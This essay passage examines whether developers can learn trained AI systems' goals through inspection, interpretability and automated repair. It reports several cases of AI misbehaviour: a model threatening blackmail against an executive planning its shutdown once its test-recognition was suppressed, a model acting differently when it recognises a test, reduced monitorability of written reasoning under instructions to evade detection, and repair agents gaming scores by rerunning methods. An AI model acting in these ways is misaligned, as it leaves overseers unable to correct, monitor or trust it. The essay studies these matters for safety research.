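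They also disagree about new conditions. Suppose a system behaves well in a million randomly chosen situations. We can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three in a million situations of the same kind, but we have no such limit for situations of another kind. Drives such as curiosity or fear of death make behavior in new conditions harder to predict, because they don't specify any particular action. Fear of death once led people to pray for the sick and later led them to eradicate smallpox with a vaccine, which someone who had seen only the prayers would not have predicted. An AI with similarly general goals might also do very different things once it could invent new technology.

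Critics expect the gap to shrink as training covers more kinds of situation, and the varied safety training in the Anthropic experiment is some evidence for that. Adding a small share of levels with the coin somewhere else also made the failure much rarer in CoinRun. Defenders reply that nobody can safely include the most important situation, in which the system could really escape human control, and that a capable system might recognise an imitation of it. If they are right, developers would need a way to identify a system's goals other than watching its behaviour.

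## Inspection and correction

Developers who want to know a system's goals can examine its internals as well as its behavior. They can read every weight in a language model, save a copy at any stage of training, rerun training from that copy with different data, and test the result before releasing it. Nobody could do any of this while natural selection was shaping the human brain. A critic can therefore accept the evolutionary account of contraception and still doubt that it applies to machine learning.

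Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose based their essay *AI is easy to control* on this point. Parents, teachers and courts can reward, punish or persuade a person, but they can't adjust the connections in that person's brain. Developers, by contrast, choose a model's training data and adjust every weight towards the behaviour they want. They can also test identical copies of the model on thousands of versions of the same temptation, and no copy has any memory of the other tests. Belrose later said that the argument applies even if AI doesn't resemble today's language models, as long as people use this kind of direct adjustment. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic and replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

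Pope and Belrose also expected training to dismantle a model's secret plan, because the circuitry behind it could be doing something useful instead. Byrnes objected that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Training also puts little or no pressure on a hidden goal that doesn't change the model's answers.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Reading Llama 3's 70 billion weights at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the model was honest. The post accepts that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but argues that the slow pace of research into what they mean undermines it.

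"Access" covers four abilities that evolution lacked: seeing a system's parts, knowing what those parts do, predicting how the system will behave, and repairing its faults. Developers are much better at some of these than at others.

### Seeing the parts

Developers can record every number that their own models compute while answering a question, then rerun the question with one number changed. Neuroscientists can do nothing comparable with a brain. In 2024 they published a wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but they made it from a dead fly, so it doesn't include the brain's activity. No such map exists for a human brain. There is even less evidence about our ancestors' brains, because soft tissue rarely fossilises.

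Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale. Lenski's laboratory has frozen samples of evolving bacteria since 1988 and can restart the experiment from any of them. Human evolution can't be rerun this way because nobody has such samples of the apes from which people evolved. Similarly, most outsiders can't restart the training of commercial AI models from a saved copy, because the companies keep the weights private.

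### Knowing what the parts do

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) note that evolution follows simple principles but produces very intricate mechanisms, and that simple training algorithms seem to do the same. They therefore study a model much as a biologist studies an organism, with instruments that reveal its inner structure and experiments that disturb it.

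The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the line-break study. Single neurons in such a network often respond to several unrelated things, so they built a more readable copy of part of it, with 30 million features that each tend to respond to one recognisable idea. They then traced which features activated which others for a given prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones in the real model changed its answer to "Sacramento". The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin in addition to the two-step route.

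The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained just a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also warn that they chose to present the cases that worked. Their results show that particular mechanisms exist, but not how much of the model works the same way.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a cheaper tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network reads and updates. The last version of the list determines the next token. The new tool, the Jacobian lens, translates earlier versions of the list into words that the model is inclined to say, now or later:

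1. Take the list *h* at some layer, and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the final list *h′* at that position and every later one. Backpropagation supplies these slopes, as it does in training.
2. Average the slopes over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a table, *J* = average of ∂*h′*/∂*h*.
3. To read the model's activity on a new text, multiply the current list by *J*, then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

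The averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to output a word when a certain pattern is active.

The main finding is that the model computes with these patterns as well as using them to prepare words for output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the paper, describes two experiments in which researchers swapped one pattern for another. In the first, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the reading, though it was in neither the question nor the answer, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In the second, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so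 four different computations must have used the same pattern.

These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and most of its work doesn't involve them. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

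The researchers compare this division with global workspace theory. In this theory of the human brain, many specialised systems work unconsciously and in parallel, and a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small channel that all of them can read. Nobody designed such a channel into the model.

Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they mostly find it impressive but disagree about how much it establishes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, say that their own field hopes to swap one conscious thought for another but can't yet do so. Researchers at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, and a colleague accept that some of the model's patterns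 have a privileged role, but they aren't convinced that these patterns form one unified system. They also point out that the lens can only find concepts that match a single token, so it may miss ordinary ones such as "sheepdog".

Neel Nanda, who also studied the Othello network, repeated some of the experiments on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Several worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because his team made mistakes or the model was weaker. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, but also to produce many false alarms.

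Researchers therefore know some of what the parts do, but not all of it. Kumar and colleagues suspected that large models are disorganized inside. Four computations can share one pattern, which is evidence of some order, but most of the activity lies outside the part that researchers can read with the lens.

### Predicting behaviour

Developers are worse at predicting what a model will do, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

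Someone who had watched only the model's behaviour would have been too confident that it was safe. Nanda is cautious about this experiment because suppressing a pattern also changes which words the model tends to write, and that alone could change its answer.

Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models gives more direct evidence. Anthropic says its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Its investigators could not find a single root cause, although they could examine the models. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, but it still finds it hard to identify a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

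Many developers also rely on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This is convenient because people or other models can read it. But a model may leave things out, and it can do some reasoning without writing anything, as the spider example shows.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's more detailed safety document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it concerns what Astra can do more than what it normally does. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but fewer flags are less reassuring when the monitor is also less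 reliable. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their chain of thought.

A model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which activity passes through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company that makes Astra to lead work on an industry standard.

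Engineers can therefore lose the advantage of inspection by choosing a design that is more capable but harder to inspect, and competition may give them a reason to do so.

### Repairing faults

Repair has made faster progress, at least for faults that someone can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that search for ways to retrain other models. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting a faulty measure of success instead of doing the task). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and checked its score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

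The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model scores 40% before retraining and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which a single poor result lowers more than it would a plain average. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of about 43% and a plain average of 63%.

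Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a result.

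In a further experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, they closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closes 72% of it.

The repairs may have harmed the model in ways the study's safeguards missed. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were so small that a drop of roughly 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers also didn't check whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by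 rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, though none of these attempts became a reported result.

The larger limit is that an agent can only improve what a test measures. Some faults are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them. Others may appear only after days of work, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour. Repeated testing and repair can also leave unintended goals in place if they produce good scores, and engineers may still choose the wrong objective.

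Another experiment in the July paper combined repair with inspection. Researchers trained a model only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, not on how to do the task. The model then behaved less dishonestly in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the patterns corresponding to those words largely undid the improvement. This gives the researchers evidence about why the repair worked, which a test score alone can't provide.

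### What inspection changes

A search can produce intelligence without anyone inspecting it, as evolution did, but inspection might make the search faster, as Turing hoped.

Inspection matters more for the claim that trained systems will surprise their makers as people would have surprised evolution. No one was there to notice human desires separating from reproduction, so Pope and Belrose are right that human history can't show that such a separation must go unnoticed when someone is looking. But the incidents at Anthropic show that people can have all the weights, test a model before release and still be surprised. How often this happens will depend on whether inspection methods improve as fast as the models.

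*Quick takes* raises the concern that people studying the insides of networks may learn how to build more capable AI before they learn how to give an AI the right goals. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, since someone who finds a wasteful mechanism in a model can use the discovery to design a better model. The July paper doesn't settle which will come first, because it gives developers both a new way to detect bad intentions and a clearer picture of how models reason.

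Inspection also changes how people can test claims about minds. When Betty the crow bent a wire into a hook, observers had to infer her thinking from her behavior and what they knew about related animals. With a language model, researchers can guess at an intermediate thought, replace it and see whether the answer changes. Dehaene and Naccache think such tools, together with brain recordings from large groups of neurons, can now resolve the dispute over whether language models are merely parrots. The tools can at least settle parts of it, such as whether a model uses an intermediate step. They can't by themselves show whether a model feels anything, and Anthropic says its experiments don't show this.

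The same tools can test, one feature at a time, whether training and evolution produce similar things. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a shared workspace may be a general solution that brains and networks both reach because flexible reasoning requires it. Nanda explains the patterns in the model more simply, arguing that any network that calculates in several steps has to store intermediate results somewhere, and that a format many circuits can read is efficient. If Nanda is right, the resemblance has a cause that could operate in both evolution and training.

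Claude's workspace also differs clearly from the brain's. The brain sustains its workspace with signals that loop back through the same circuits, while Claude's develops in a single pass through the layers. Claude's also consists almost entirely of words, whereas people can think in images, sounds and movements. Because Claude learned from human writing, it might have picked up some of this organisation from us. Researchers could check by looking for a similar workspace in a network trained on something other than human language, such as protein sequences or the moves of a game.
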